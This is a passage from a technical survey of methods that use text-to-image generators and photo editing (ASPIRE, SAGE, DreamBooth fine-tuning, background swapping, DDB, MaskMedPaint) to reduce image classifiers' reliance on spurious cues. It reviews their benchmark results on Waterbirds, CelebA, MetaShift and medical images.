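Because the altered images derived from Hard ImageNet photographs, Li and colleagues also collected a separate test set of difficult real photographs. They compared their method with ordinary augmentation, meaning fine-tuning on flipped, rotated, cropped and recoloured copies. Averaged over the four classes, top-5 accuracy on the separate test set was:

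| Network | Original | Ordinary augmentation | Altered-caption images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 78.0% | 82.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.2% | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| VGG-16 | 61.5% | 61.3% | 64.2% |

The gains over the original networks are 2.6 to 3.6 points, but they vary by class. ResNet-50 improved by 10.5 points on howler monkeys and not at all on dog sleds. The VGG-16 percentages for single classes all equal whole numbers of pictures out of 65, 70 or 80, so the test sets were probably about that size. If so, VGG-16's gain of 1.5 points on skis is one photograph.

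The test also doesn't separate photographs that contain the spurious cue from those that lack it, so a gain could come from better recognition in general. The caption edits aren't designed to change any particular cue. One edit put a dog sled on "a deserted beach covered in snow", which changes the scenery but keeps the snow, a likely shortcut for that class.

### Finding the cue before generating

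*ASPIRE* adds a search for the cue. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *ASPIRE*, begin with a classifier that has had standard training and draw a random sample of the training images that it classifies correctly. (Their introduction mentions misclassified images, but their algorithm uses correctly classified ones. This makes sense, because the search looks for right answers that turn wrong.)

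A captioning model describes each picture. GPT-4 receives the caption and the label, lists the foreground objects other than the labelled one, names the background and suggests a contrasting background. For a picture of a man with two dogs and a sled in the snow, labelled "dog sled", it lists the man, the dogs and the snow, and suggests a desert. The program then removes one listed object at a time, using separate tools to locate the object, trace its outline and fill the hole. An image editor that follows written instructions replaces the background. If the classifier's prediction is now wrong after an edit, the program records the removed item as a suspected cue and keeps the edited picture. Finally, it merges near-synonyms, such as "dog" and "two dogs", and keeps the three items that caused the most errors in each class.

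The resulting lists are mostly plausible. They contain lakes, beaches and river banks for waterbirds; forests, woods and branches for landbirds; and dogs and snow for dog sleds. For blond hair, the only item is "woman" or "lady". Ghosh and colleagues obtained these lists without group labels. But a wrong answer after an item is erased does not prove that the item was spurious. The leading item for "space bar", for example, was the keyboard. A space bar is part of a keyboard, so erasing the keyboard probably erases the space bar too.

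Ghosh and colleagues then use the edited pictures to adapt Stable Diffusion through textual inversion, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and learns a new numerical encoding for one word, in this case the class label. An encoding learned from edited pictures of dog sleds without dogs should make the generator produce more such images, which it often fails to do when simply asked for a dog sled without a dog. The researchers add the new images to the training set and retrain the classifier. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they added only as many images as the minority groups already had (240 for Waterbirds).

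Under standard training, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.4% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 50.5% on CelebA. The largest gain was on Hard ImageNet, from 12.6% to 50.1%. Ghosh and colleagues count 19,097 images with the spurious cues in its training set and none without them. The case for generation is strongest here because there is nothing to reweight. The reported average accuracy on Hard ImageNet rose from 74.3% to 96.5%, but half of the test images lack the cue, and if those score 50.1%, a plain average cannot exceed about 75%. The reported average must therefore use some other weighting, and it is unclear what it measures.

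Two comparisons suggest that which images are added matters more than how many. When the researchers added images from an earlier generation method not designed to remove cues, worst-group accuracy under standard training fell on all four of their datasets, for example from 74.4% to 71.8% on Waterbirds. They think these images reproduce the correlation already in the training set. When they trained on the edited photographs alone, worst-group accuracy averaged 65.8%, compared with 71.8% for the full method, so generation helped beyond the edits, at least with the editing tools they used. Those tools sometimes changed the animal along with the background, and removing a person who wore glasses could remove the glasses too.

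### Fine-tuning the generator on each group

When a dataset has group labels, there is no need to search for the cue. But a general-purpose generator makes nature photographs, while the images in Waterbirds are cut-out birds pasted onto scenery. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an unmodified Stable Diffusion with three ways of adapting it to each group's training images.

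Basu and colleagues adapt the generator to each group in three ways. The first, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a separate small correction to the generator for each group, using as many images as the smallest group contains (56 for Waterbirds). The second is DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a generator to draw a particular object, such as someone's dog, from a handful of photographs. It ties the object to a new word, written [V], so that "photo of a [V] dog" produces that dog. Basu and colleagues instead let [V] stand for a whole group, with up to 100 of the group's images as examples. But blond men, for instance, resemble one another less than photographs of one dog do. The third method, Clustered DreamBooth, therefore sorts each group into clusters of similar images and trains one DreamBooth model per cluster. Each group gets roughly one cluster for every 20 images in the smallest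 group, up to a maximum of 20, which gives three clusters per group for Waterbirds and 20 for CelebA.

The researchers generated 5,000 images per group with each version. They used CLIP to score every image by how well it matched the class name and how close it was to the average of the group's real images, and kept the top-scoring 75%. They trained a ResNet-50 on these balanced, entirely generated images, then froze its features and refitted the final layer on the full set of real photographs, drawing equally from each class. Fine-tuning the whole network on the real photographs could have taught it the spurious correlation.

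Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used UTKFace, a collection of faces in which the label is gender and the spurious feature is age. To see what happens as the bias grows, they also made versions in which 99.9% of the training images follow the correlation. In a Waterbirds training set of the usual size, that would leave about five images that break it. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA, original | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace, original | UTKFace, 99.9% |
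|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 29.0% | 47.8% | 31.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 23.5% | 88.9% | 27.2% | 81.6% | 30.5% |
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 74.6% | 69.9% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 86.5% | 61.5% | 82.3% | 73.5% | 68.6% | 64.5% |
| DreamBooth | 89.3% | 82.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% | 84.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 60.5% |

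Group DRO beats every generator on the original datasets, but under the severe bias its accuracy on Waterbirds drops by 68 points, to below that of standard training. The accuracy of Clustered DreamBooth drops by 4 points. Supporters of generation would predict this result when a group has only a handful of images to reweight.

In the severe case, the generators also lacked enough suitable minority images to copy. To make waterbirds on land, Basu and colleagues took the model they had trained on waterbirds on water, emphasised land in the prompt and told the generator to avoid water. The bird's appearance came from the dataset, and the land came from Stable Diffusion's original training. Group DRO uses only the dataset, so the comparison is between methods that draw on different information. The methods can also be combined. When the researchers trained a network on Clustered DreamBooth images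 and then applied group DRO to the severely biased real data, worst-group accuracy was 81.8% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA, far above group DRO alone.

The generated images accounted for most of this method's performance. On the original Waterbirds, the network trained on Clustered DreamBooth images scored 87.4% on its worst group before its final layer was trained on real Waterbirds photographs, and 88.1% afterwards. However, its starting weights came from real ImageNet photographs, and the generator had trained on Waterbirds. The number of generated images mattered less. Increasing the total from 5,000 to 20,000 raised the result from 87.8% to 88.8% with Clustered DreamBooth, but lowered it from 89.3% to 88.3% with plain DreamBooth. A generator adapted to 56 pictures may produce only limited useful variety, however many images it makes.

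A lack of variety in the generated images hurt accuracy on UTKFace. On the original dataset, plain DreamBooth did 16 points worse than standard training. Its pictures of girls covered a narrow range of ages and ethnic backgrounds, and clustering widened the range and raised accuracy to 76.0%. In the severely biased version, all three adapted generators did worse than unmodified Stable Diffusion. The researchers found that many of the Clustered DreamBooth images of girls were grey, some showed boys, and others did not resemble the dataset. With hardly any real images of girls for comparison, the filter could check only whether an image matched its text description.

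### Learned tokens in place of words

Basu and colleagues need to know the groups, and ASPIRE needs a caption that mentions the cue. SAGE, proposed by Luo and colleagues, needs neither. It uses the observation that images with the same conspicuous background tend to lie close together in a pretrained network's feature space, even if nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

SAGE first uses CLIP to convert every training image into a list of numbers, then clusters the images within each class. The clustering method, affinity propagation, does not need the number of clusters to be set in advance. It finds representative images by repeatedly updating two scores for each pair of images. The first score measures how well a candidate would represent an image compared with the other candidates, and the second measures how much support the candidate has from the rest of the images. When the scores settle,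 each image joins the candidate for which the sum of the two scores is highest.

To check whether the clusters track the spurious feature, Luo and colleagues compared them with the true group labels, which SAGE never uses. They measured purity, the share of images whose background (or gender) is the most common one in their cluster. Clustering the training and validation images together gave 180 clusters and 93.7% purity on Waterbirds, 1,089 clusters and 98.2% on CelebA, and 113 clusters and 72.5% on MetaShift. For comparison, putting each class into a single cluster would give 86.0% on Waterbirds, because most birds have the usual background, but only 58.0% on CelebA and 63.2% on MetaShift. The clusters therefore recover gender in CelebA very well, but the backgrounds in the other two datasets only partly.

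Next, SAGE gives every cluster $k$ a new word, or *token*, $t_k$, and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the training images with captions of the form

> a photo of [class label], [$t_k$]

Each token starts with the same numerical encoding as the word "photo". Training then adjusts the tokens together with a LoRA correction, while the class label stays fixed as an ordinary word. Each token comes to encode what the images in its cluster share beyond their class, such as a lake behind the bird, because this helps the generator reconstruct them. Luo and colleagues show Waterbirds examples in which changing the token changes the scenery. Two of the tokens, each from a cluster of only 25 images, produce birds on the "wrong" background.

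SAGE then generates more images for the small clusters. In its basic form, the rule picks a token with a probability inversely proportional to the size $N_k$ of its cluster:

$$P(t_k) = \frac{1/N_k}{\sum_j 1/N_j}$$

If one cluster has 1,000 images and another has 50, the inverses of their sizes are 0.001 and 0.02, which add up to 0.021. The large cluster gets 0.001/0.021, or about 5%, of the generated images, and the small one gets 0.02/0.021, or about 95%. SAGE generates as many images as the training set already has, in this case 1,050. The large cluster gets 50 of them and the small one gets 1,000, so both end up with 1,050.

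The balance is exact only with two clusters. If there is a third with 5 images, it receives about 90% of the new ones and ends up with roughly 1,005, while the other two end up with 145 and 960. The smallest clusters therefore get most of the new images, whatever made them small. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some small clusters may reflect an unusual pose or lighting instead of a broken spurious correlation.

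The rule also depends on how finely the clustering happens to divide the images. Suppose it splits the 1,000 similar pictures into 20 clusters of 50. There are now 21 clusters of equal size, and the rare one gets 1/21 of the generated images, about 5% instead of 95%. To prevent this, SAGE compares the learned tokens within each class and merges those with very similar encodings into a group $G_m$. It then applies the inverse rule to whole groups and divides each group's share equally among its tokens:

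$$P(t_k) = \frac{1}{|G_m|} \cdot \frac{1/N(G_m)}{\sum_{G'} 1/N(G')}$$

where $|G_m|$ is the number of tokens in the group and $N(G_m)$ the number of training images. In the example, the 20 tokens merge into a group of 1,000 images, the rare cluster gets its 95% back, and each of the 20 tokens receives about 0.24%. The sum runs over the groups of all classes, so the rule also favours small classes, such as blond people in CelebA. How similar two tokens must be before they merge depends on a setting that Luo and colleagues chose separately for each dataset.

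SAGE trains a ResNet-50 classifier in the standard way on the real and generated images together, then retrains its last layer on a small balanced set. This set normally consists of real images with group labels, but SAGE instead generates the same number of images for every merged group. The set for Waterbirds has 468 images, with 12 per group, so merging left 39 groups. The set is balanced across these groups, which are not necessarily the benchmark's four groups.

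Luo and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies, with SAGE's averaged over three runs:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Best earlier method without group labels | 88.7% | 78.0% | 73.5% |
| SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Best method with group labels | 92.9% | 88.9% | 78.3% |

SAGE improves on standard training by a large margin on all three datasets, although most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from retraining the last layer. Its lead over earlier methods without group labels is clear on CelebA and MetaShift but less than a point on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, it also scores slightly higher than the methods that use group labels, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The results for the other methods come from earlier papers, so differences in training may account for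 part of any gap.

### What a description can and cannot specify

Prabhu and colleagues started from captions because a caption keeps the conspicuous contents of a picture and leaves out most of the rest, and because changing one word is much easier than changing one thing in a grid of pixels. A description can also specify a combination that is absent from the training set, but someone has to think of that combination. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), which gives the birds in Waterbirds new backgrounds, uses four fixed descriptions: a calm ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain landscape and a mossy forest floor. Repeated generation will vary the trees and the waves, but it is unlikely to produce a car park or a snowy field.

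Some spurious features have no everyday name. Captions from a model will not include the slight colour cast of one hospital's scanner, for example, so ASPIRE would never test it. SAGE's tokens could in principle capture such a feature, because they encode whatever the pictures in a cluster have in common. But the tokens are not human-readable, so a researcher has to generate pictures with a token and judge by eye what it stands for.

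A longer description supplies only some of the detail that a short one leaves out. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) used thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate training sets for 200 ImageNet classes, then trained classifiers on the generated images alone and tested them on real photographs. When the prompt was just the class name, newer models tended to produce worse training data, even though they follow prompts more faithfully. Their images were more alike and covered less of the variety in real photographs. In a similar test of object detection, average precision (a score for finding and labelling objects) was 20.2 with real training images, 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, and 3.1 with images from Qwen-Image, released in 2025. SAGE uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, and these results give little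 reason to expect that switching to a newer generator alone would improve it. However, the study did not fine-tune the generators or mix in real photographs, so it does not settle the question.

Detailed captions recovered much of the lost variety, but the researchers got them by having a language model describe real photographs from the training set. That set has only 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, so the best captions are scarce for a group that already has few images.

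The captions also improved shapes and layout much more than texture. To test how much a classifier could learn from each, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers on depth maps, which contain only shape, and limited others to tiny patches of the picture. The gap between real and generated training data was much wider for the patches, and detailed captions barely narrowed it.

Part of the loss occurs before any caption is used. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each picture, so the researchers passed real photographs through its encoder and decoder, without generating anything, and trained classifiers on the result. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but for classifiers restricted to fine detail it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. No caption can restore detail that the encoder has discarded. For birds, where the label depends on the species,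 some of that detail may be in the plumage.

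## The case for editing real photographs instead

Text-to-image generators redraw the whole picture, including the bird, and lose some of the fine detail that distinguishes one species from another. Researchers who prefer editing keep the bird's pixels from a real photograph and change only the background, so the pose and plumage stay real.

Proponents of editing real photographs also argue that the edited photograph and its original differ in one factor, so if a classifier's prediction changes, that factor must be the reason. The same reasoning supports both replacing the background behind a bird and replacing the bird while keeping the background. Researchers have tried both and disagree about which part of the picture should stay real.

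### Cutting and recombining photographs

Chang and colleagues tested both edits on Waterbirds in 2021. To keep the label, they replaced everything around the bird with random noise. To change it, they erased the bird and used an inpainting network to fill the gap with background. They measured accuracy on the test pictures in which bird and background disagree, pooling the two minority groups. Standard training scored 76.1%. Noise backgrounds raised that to 80.7%, erased birds to 85.6%, and the two together to 89.6%. The gain from erasing birds depended on how they filled the gap, because using shuffled pixels instead of the inpainting network lowered accuracy to 71.7%.

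When there are only two classes, erasing the bird shifts probability from "waterbird" to "landbird", or the reverse. An empty lake therefore counts as a landbird and an empty forest as a waterbird, which reverses the correlation in the ordinary training pictures. Part of the gain may come from the two correlations offsetting each other while the network still uses the background. Accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings fell from 98.4% to 95.2%, which is consistent with this explanation.

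The edits helped much less on the camera-trap photographs from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The area under the curve measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above the rest, with guessing at 50%. At new locations, it rose from 70.2% to 72.3% with both edits, a gain about the size of the variation between runs.

Chang's group needed a box or an outline for every animal. Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, got their masks from the classifier itself. They take a network with standard training and compute which pixels contributed most to its answer. They then blank out the picture a fifth at a time, starting with the least important pixels. The loss stays low until the blanking reaches what the network relies on, then climbs steeply, and they set the mask at that point. The procedure can't determine whether the remaining part is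 the bird or the background, so they run the method under both assumptions and keep the one with the higher worst-group accuracy on the validation set. On Waterbirds, the better assumption was that the network relied on the bird. That network's worst-group accuracy was still only 70.8%, so a network can rely mostly on the bird and still use the background enough to fail.

The next step combines two pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$ with different labels:

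$$\hat{x} = m_1 \odot x_1 + (1-m_1) \odot (1-m_2) \odot x_2 + (1-m_1) \odot m_2 \odot b$$

The first picture supplies the object and the label, and the second supplies the background. The masks $m_1$ and $m_2$ mark the two objects, and the average colour $b$ fills any part of the second object's area that the first does not cover. Hosseini Noohdani's group uses only pictures with low loss, which mostly come from the majority groups, so a landbird from a forest usually ends up on water. They then retrain the last layer on the originals and the composites.

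Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 92.3% on Waterbirds and from 61.3% to 78.3% on MetaShift. The method uses no generator, so a diffusion-based edit has to beat these figures to justify using one. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 81.9%, which is further below the best methods. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues explain that blond hair in CelebA also tends to have more volume, and a cut-out of the hair includes its volume as well as its colour.

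The newest method of this kind, described in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), drops another requirement. One person spent a little over four hours marking which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contained part of a bird in 287 Waterbirds pictures. A small network learned from these marks to find the bird in all the other pictures. The program then cuts out the birds, fills the gaps they leave, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds at varying sizes and angles.

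Background swapping can create images of the minority groups from the majority images alone. To test their method, the researchers removed all 240 minority images from the training set. Standard training then scored 33.4% on the worst group, and none of the five other general-purpose training methods they tried did better. Their reimplementation of Chang's method scored 79.1%, and their own method scored 92.2%.

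Roder and Schweighofer also found that the quality of the fill hardly mattered. Filling each gap with the picture's average colour scored only about 2 points lower than using an inpainting network. The apparent conflict with the 2021 result arises because the fill plays a different role in the two methods. When a researcher erases the bird and labels the result "not a waterbird", a botched fill is a cue to that label. The fill carries no information about the label if birds of both classes appear over filled gaps.

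Scores on Waterbirds overstate how well these methods work, because cutting out birds and pasting them onto other backgrounds is also how the test set was made. Roder and Schweighofer did get gains on images that weren't composites, though these images came from text-to-image models. On the hardest many-to-many version of Spawrious, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3%, with wide variation between runs. On a set of vehicle images they generated themselves, it rose from 9.5% to 87.2%.

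*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to ImageNet, which is too large for anyone to check every mask by hand. A segmentation model proposes up to three masks per image, and six trained classifiers score them. A mask scores well if the classifiers can identify the class from the object alone but not from the remaining background. The program also discards any background that is at least 80% inpainted.

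The benefit depended on how the network was trained otherwise. A mid-sized vision transformer went from 69.5% to 75.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs when the rest of its training used only basic augmentation, but stayed at 81.9% when it already used strong augmentation. A ResNet-50 gained half a point. Xiao's group had found that training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, so even the smaller results are encouraging. The grading has a weakness, however. If the classifiers have learned to recognise hummingbirds by their feeders, the highest score may go to an outline that takes in the feeder as well as the bird. The cue would then travel with the object to every new background. (The score does include a penalty for objects that are too large.)

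### Replacing the animal and keeping the scene

In *DDB* (diffusion-driven balancing), Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) keep the background of a photograph and use a diffusion model to turn the object into one of the other class. They argue that recombining cut-outs often produces poor composites and offers little control over what they show. A diffusion model can draw the new object to suit the scene.

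Before editing a photograph, such as one of a sparrow in a bamboo forest, the method learns a new word for each class by textual inversion, which ASPIRE also uses. It adjusts the encoding of the word $C_{\text{waterbird}}$ until Stable Diffusion reconstructs images of a few dozen real waterbirds from the prompt "A photo of a [$C_{\text{waterbird}}$] bird".

The pipeline selects the sparrow because a classifier with standard training has a low loss on it. A low loss suggests that the bird and the background indicate the same label, and 1,292 of the 1,300 landbirds selected this way were on land. LangSAM, a segmentation model that accepts text prompts, is then given the prompt "bird" and returns a mask $M$ that is 1 on the sparrow and 0 elsewhere.

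Next, the method adds noise inside the mask only:

$$z_t = (1-M) \odot z_0 + M \odot \left(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon\right)$$

Here $z_0$ is the compressed photograph, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ grows. Outside the mask, the formula copies the forest. Inside it, at a step where $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.01$, the formula mixes the sparrow at 10% of its strength with the noise at 99.5%. When the generator removes the noise under the waterbird prompt, it draws a waterbird where the sparrow was. The label changes from landbird to waterbird, so the picture joins a group that had 56 members.

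This edit has two limitations. The formula works on the compressed photograph, so even the untouched forest loses some fine detail when it passes through the encoder and decoder. The new bird also has to fit the old bird's outline, so a duck that replaces a sparrow may have the right plumage but still be shaped like a sparrow.

The generator may also fail to draw a waterbird, so the program runs two tests on each result. The first uses the classifier with standard training. Let $\psi$ be the probability this classifier gives to the old label, landbird, for the edited picture, and $\Psi$ the average probability it gives to that label over all training landbirds. The program discards the picture if $\psi \ge \Psi$. For example, if the average is 0.97 and the edited picture still gets 0.98, the edit has probably changed nothing that matters.

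The second test uses *integrated gradients*, a way of dividing a change in a network's output among the pixels responsible. Let $x$ be the original, $x'$ the edited picture, and $f_{i'}$ the classifier's score for the new label. The contribution of pixel $k$ is

$$\text{IG}_k = (x'_k - x_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{i'}\big(x + a(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x'_k}\, da$$

The integral adds up the score's sensitivity to that pixel along a straight path from the original picture to the edited one. The contributions inside the mask sum to $\rho$, and the program keeps the picture only if $\rho$ exceeds a threshold. The contributions of all pixels sum to the total change in the score, so if nothing outside the mask had changed, $\rho$ would equal the rise in the waterbird score. The threshold on $\rho$ catches edits that the first test misses. For example, if the generator turns the sparrow into a smudge,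 the landbird probability may fall without any evidence of a waterbird.

These tests rejected 531 of the 1,300 edited landbirds, leaving 769 new waterbirds, nearly all of them on land. They also rejected 393 of about 1,100 edited waterbirds. Both tests use the classifier that the method is meant to correct, so they may reject the wrong pictures. For example, a perfect waterbird in a forest would fail the first test if the classifier confidently labeled it a landbird, even though the training set lacks such images.

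Finally, Yazdan Parast and colleagues retrain the classifier on the real and generated images together. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{train}} + \gamma_1 L_{\text{gen1}} + \gamma_2 L_{\text{gen2}}$$

where the last two terms are the average losses on the two sets of generated images. On Waterbirds, $\gamma_1$ is 6 and $\gamma_2$ is 10, so the generated images have far more influence than their number suggests.

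Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.0% on Waterbirds, from 42.2% to 85.8% on CelebA and from 67.0% to 81.2% on MetaShift. The researchers tuned their settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so the method uses group labels for that set but not for the training set. The lead over *Decompose-and-Compose* on Waterbirds is 0.7 points, less than the sampling error of about one point on 642 test images. On CelebA the lead is about 4 points, and editing has a real advantage there because redrawing a man's short dark hair as blond leaves it short, so the new picture also breaks the link between blond hair and long hair. The method also lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 96.0% to 87.3%.

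Most of the failures begin with the mask. Many people in CelebA's "not blond" class are bald or wear hats, so there is no hair to recolour. The program discarded 7,439 edits of people without blond hair, out of about 12,000. (One table gives 120,000 selected pictures, but the breakdown by group adds up to 12,000.) In MetaShift, many pictures in the dog class show a tiny dog or none, and 299 of the 400 attempts to turn a dog into a cat were discarded.

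Sometimes LangSAM selects the face along with the hair, and the generator then redraws both. The supplement to *DDB* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to learn each class's word from minority-group pictures. If the word for "not blond" is learned from pictures of women, a redrawn face will still be a woman's, and the picture will belong to the intended group. But the person will have changed, so the edit no longer alters only one factor.

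### Keeping the animal and replacing the scene

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) make the opposite edit in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*. They object that *DDB* keeps the original backgrounds, which may preserve dataset-specific cues. The objection is weaker than it sounds, since a background that appears with both labels no longer predicts either. But their edit has a clear advantage because the classifier learns what a waterbird looks like from real waterbirds.

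For each training picture, a detector finds the bird and another model traces its outline. The inpainting model FLUX.1-Fill then generates four new backgrounds, two with water and two on land. The program pastes the original bird back on top, using a slightly shrunken and blurred mask, so that the bird's pixels haven't passed through the generator's encoder. It drops any result in which the detector no longer finds a bird. The Waterbirds training set becomes five times as large.

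If all four backgrounds come out as requested, the correlation weakens but does not vanish, because the enlarged set still includes the original pictures. Waterbirds would appear in about 30% of the pictures with water backgrounds and 17% of those with land backgrounds, compared with 85% and 1.6% before.

Yadav and colleagues argue that extra images alone are not enough. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the right label. A network can do that and still represent the background in detail, ready to use whenever the bird is hard to see. So before training on labels, they train the network to represent all versions of the same bird alike. They draw $B$ birds at random and take two versions of each, on different backgrounds. The network turns each of the $2B$ pictures into a list of numbers $z$, and the loss is

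$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}} = \frac{1}{2B} \sum_{m=1}^{2B} -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_m, z_{p(m)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n \neq m} \exp\big(\text{sim}(z_m, z_n)/\tau\big)}$$

where $p(m)$ is the other version of bird $m$, and $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. The constant $\tau$, here 0.2, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. This is a *contrastive* loss, because it rewards the network for placing a picture closer to its partner than to the other pictures.

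Suppose a picture of a gull in a forest is compared only with one picture of the same gull over a lake and one of a sparrow in a similar forest. A network that represents mainly the bird might give similarities of 0.9 to the gull and 0.5 to the sparrow, for a loss of 0.13. A network that represents mainly the background would reverse these similarities, giving a loss of 2.13. The loss therefore directly penalizes reliance on the background, and this penalty does not depend on the label.

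The first stage does not specifically train the network to recognise species, however. The two versions show the same cut-out bird, so the network could match them by pose or by a particular feather, and the loss pushes two different gulls apart just as it does a gull and a sparrow. The network learns which birds belong together in the second stage, when the researchers fine-tune it on labelled images, first giving every group equal weight and then using group DRO. They change the early layers very little, to preserve what those layers learned in the first stage. The second stage uses group labels for the training images, and the researchers assign each generated image to a group based on the prompt that produced it.

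Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% with standard training to 92.5% on Waterbirds, from 61.3% to 81.7% on MetaShift, and from 74.9% to 87.4% on a subset of NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in different contexts. The NICO++ classifier must tell foxes from wolves. It is trained on pictures of the animals in grass, outdoors, on rock and by water, then tested on pictures of them in autumn scenery or dim light. The researchers kept autumn and dim light out of their prompts, so the gain on NICO++ cannot come from having generated the test conditions in advance.

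Last-layer retraining achieves much of the improvement without new images, scoring 92.3% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on NICO++ in the same comparison. The gap is wide only on MetaShift, where last-layer retraining scores 72.8%. The MetaShift prompts specified beds, sofas, benches and bicycles, the objects that accompany cats and dogs in the training set, so the generation method got considerable help from people who knew the cue.

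Leaving out the contrastive stage lowered the Waterbirds score to 89.6%, which gives some direct support to the argument that extra images are insufficient. Comparing the method with *DDB* is harder because Yadav's group lists *DDB* at 88.4% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on MetaShift, 4.6 and 3.0 points below the figures in *DDB*'s original paper. Those gaps are larger than the differences between the two methods' own headline results. MetaShift's test set also has only 201 cats, so a score near 81% has a standard error of almost 3 points.

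### Medical images and cues without names

Asking for a "calm ocean" works because an ocean is easy to describe, but the differences between two hospitals' X-rays are hard to put into words. In *MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024), the generator therefore learns the new surroundings from images. The method assumes that a researcher has labelled images from one hospital and about 100 unlabelled images from the target hospital.

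The method first fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the labelled images. It then removes the medically relevant region from each target image, fills the gap, and uses DreamBooth to associate what remains with a made-up word. Finally, it masks the relevant region of each labelled image to protect it and uses that word to redraw the rest in the style of the target images. A doctor can inspect the edited images before anyone trains on them, which Jin and colleagues consider an advantage over methods that change the training procedure.

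One test of *MaskMedPaint* used photographs of skin lesions in which every malignant lesion in the training set had ruler markings beside it and no benign lesion did. On test pictures with the pattern reversed, standard training scored 14.6% and *MaskMedPaint* scored 34.4%. That is a large gain, but the test set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, so random guessing would score 50%. The classifier was still following the ruler more often than the lesion. Simply blanking out everything except the lesion scored 38.5%, which is too close to *MaskMedPaint*'s score to show which method is better.

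The edits explain much of this. According to a separate classifier trained to detect rulers, the method removed the ruler from 46.9% of the malignant images and added one to 39.3% of the benign ones. So 53% of the edited malignant images and 39% of the edited benign ones had rulers, and the training set still included the unedited images, in which rulers correlated perfectly with malignancy. On chest X-rays from a second hospital system, the area under the curve rose from 0.490 to 0.546, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

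The study supports editing real photographs over generating new ones. When the researchers generated skin images from text alone, or redrew whole images without a mask, the classifier still relied on the ruler. They conclude that protecting the lesion is essential.

It also reports that, in a version of Waterbirds without minority groups, adding 2,500 generated images helped about as much as adding 100 real photographs from the missing groups, and adding 5,000 helped only slightly more. The method itself needs about 100 target images, because with only 10 or 20 the generator tended to memorise them. For a task like this one, labelling those 100 images and training on them directly might work as well. Jin's group recommends using real images wherever they are available.

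### What each edit takes for granted

| Edit | What stays real | Label afterwards | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the object (Chang and colleagues) | Background | "Not this class" | No trace of the object is left |
| Swap backgrounds (Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues; Roder and Schweighofer) | Object and most of the background | Same | The mask covers the object |
| Replace the object (Yazdan Parast and colleagues) | Background | Changes | The new object really belongs to the new class |
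| Generate a background from a prompt (Yadav and colleagues) | Object | Same | Someone can name the backgrounds to vary |
| Redraw the surroundings in a learned style (Jin and colleagues) | Medically relevant region | Same | The cue lies outside that region |

All of these edits rely on the core and spurious features occupying different pixels, as birds and backgrounds do. A stain on a tissue slide colours the tumour cells as well as everything around them, so no mask can separate the stain from the cells, and an edit that leaves the cells unchanged also leaves their stain in place. Hair length in CelebA is a milder case, because hair length and hair colour share the same pixels. Editing therefore applies to a narrower set of problems than one would expect from the benchmarks.

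Where the features are separable, someone still has to find the boundary, and it is safer to make the mask too large than too small. When Roder and Schweighofer compared the two errors, masks that were too large, which included a rim of the old background, did little harm. Masks that were too small lowered worst-group accuracy sharply, probably because pieces of the original bird stay in the background and end up behind a bird of the other class.

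Even with a good outline of an object, removing it may not leave a clean background. When Bersch and colleagues removed objects from ImageNet photographs, automatic inpainting often duplicated textures, produced implausible structures or left parts of the object behind. They had a person supervise the removals and kept only backgrounds that passed inspection, which is feasible for 1,137 pictures but not for a million. Luo and colleagues object more generally that many generative methods depend on outside segmentation models or hand-curated validation sets.

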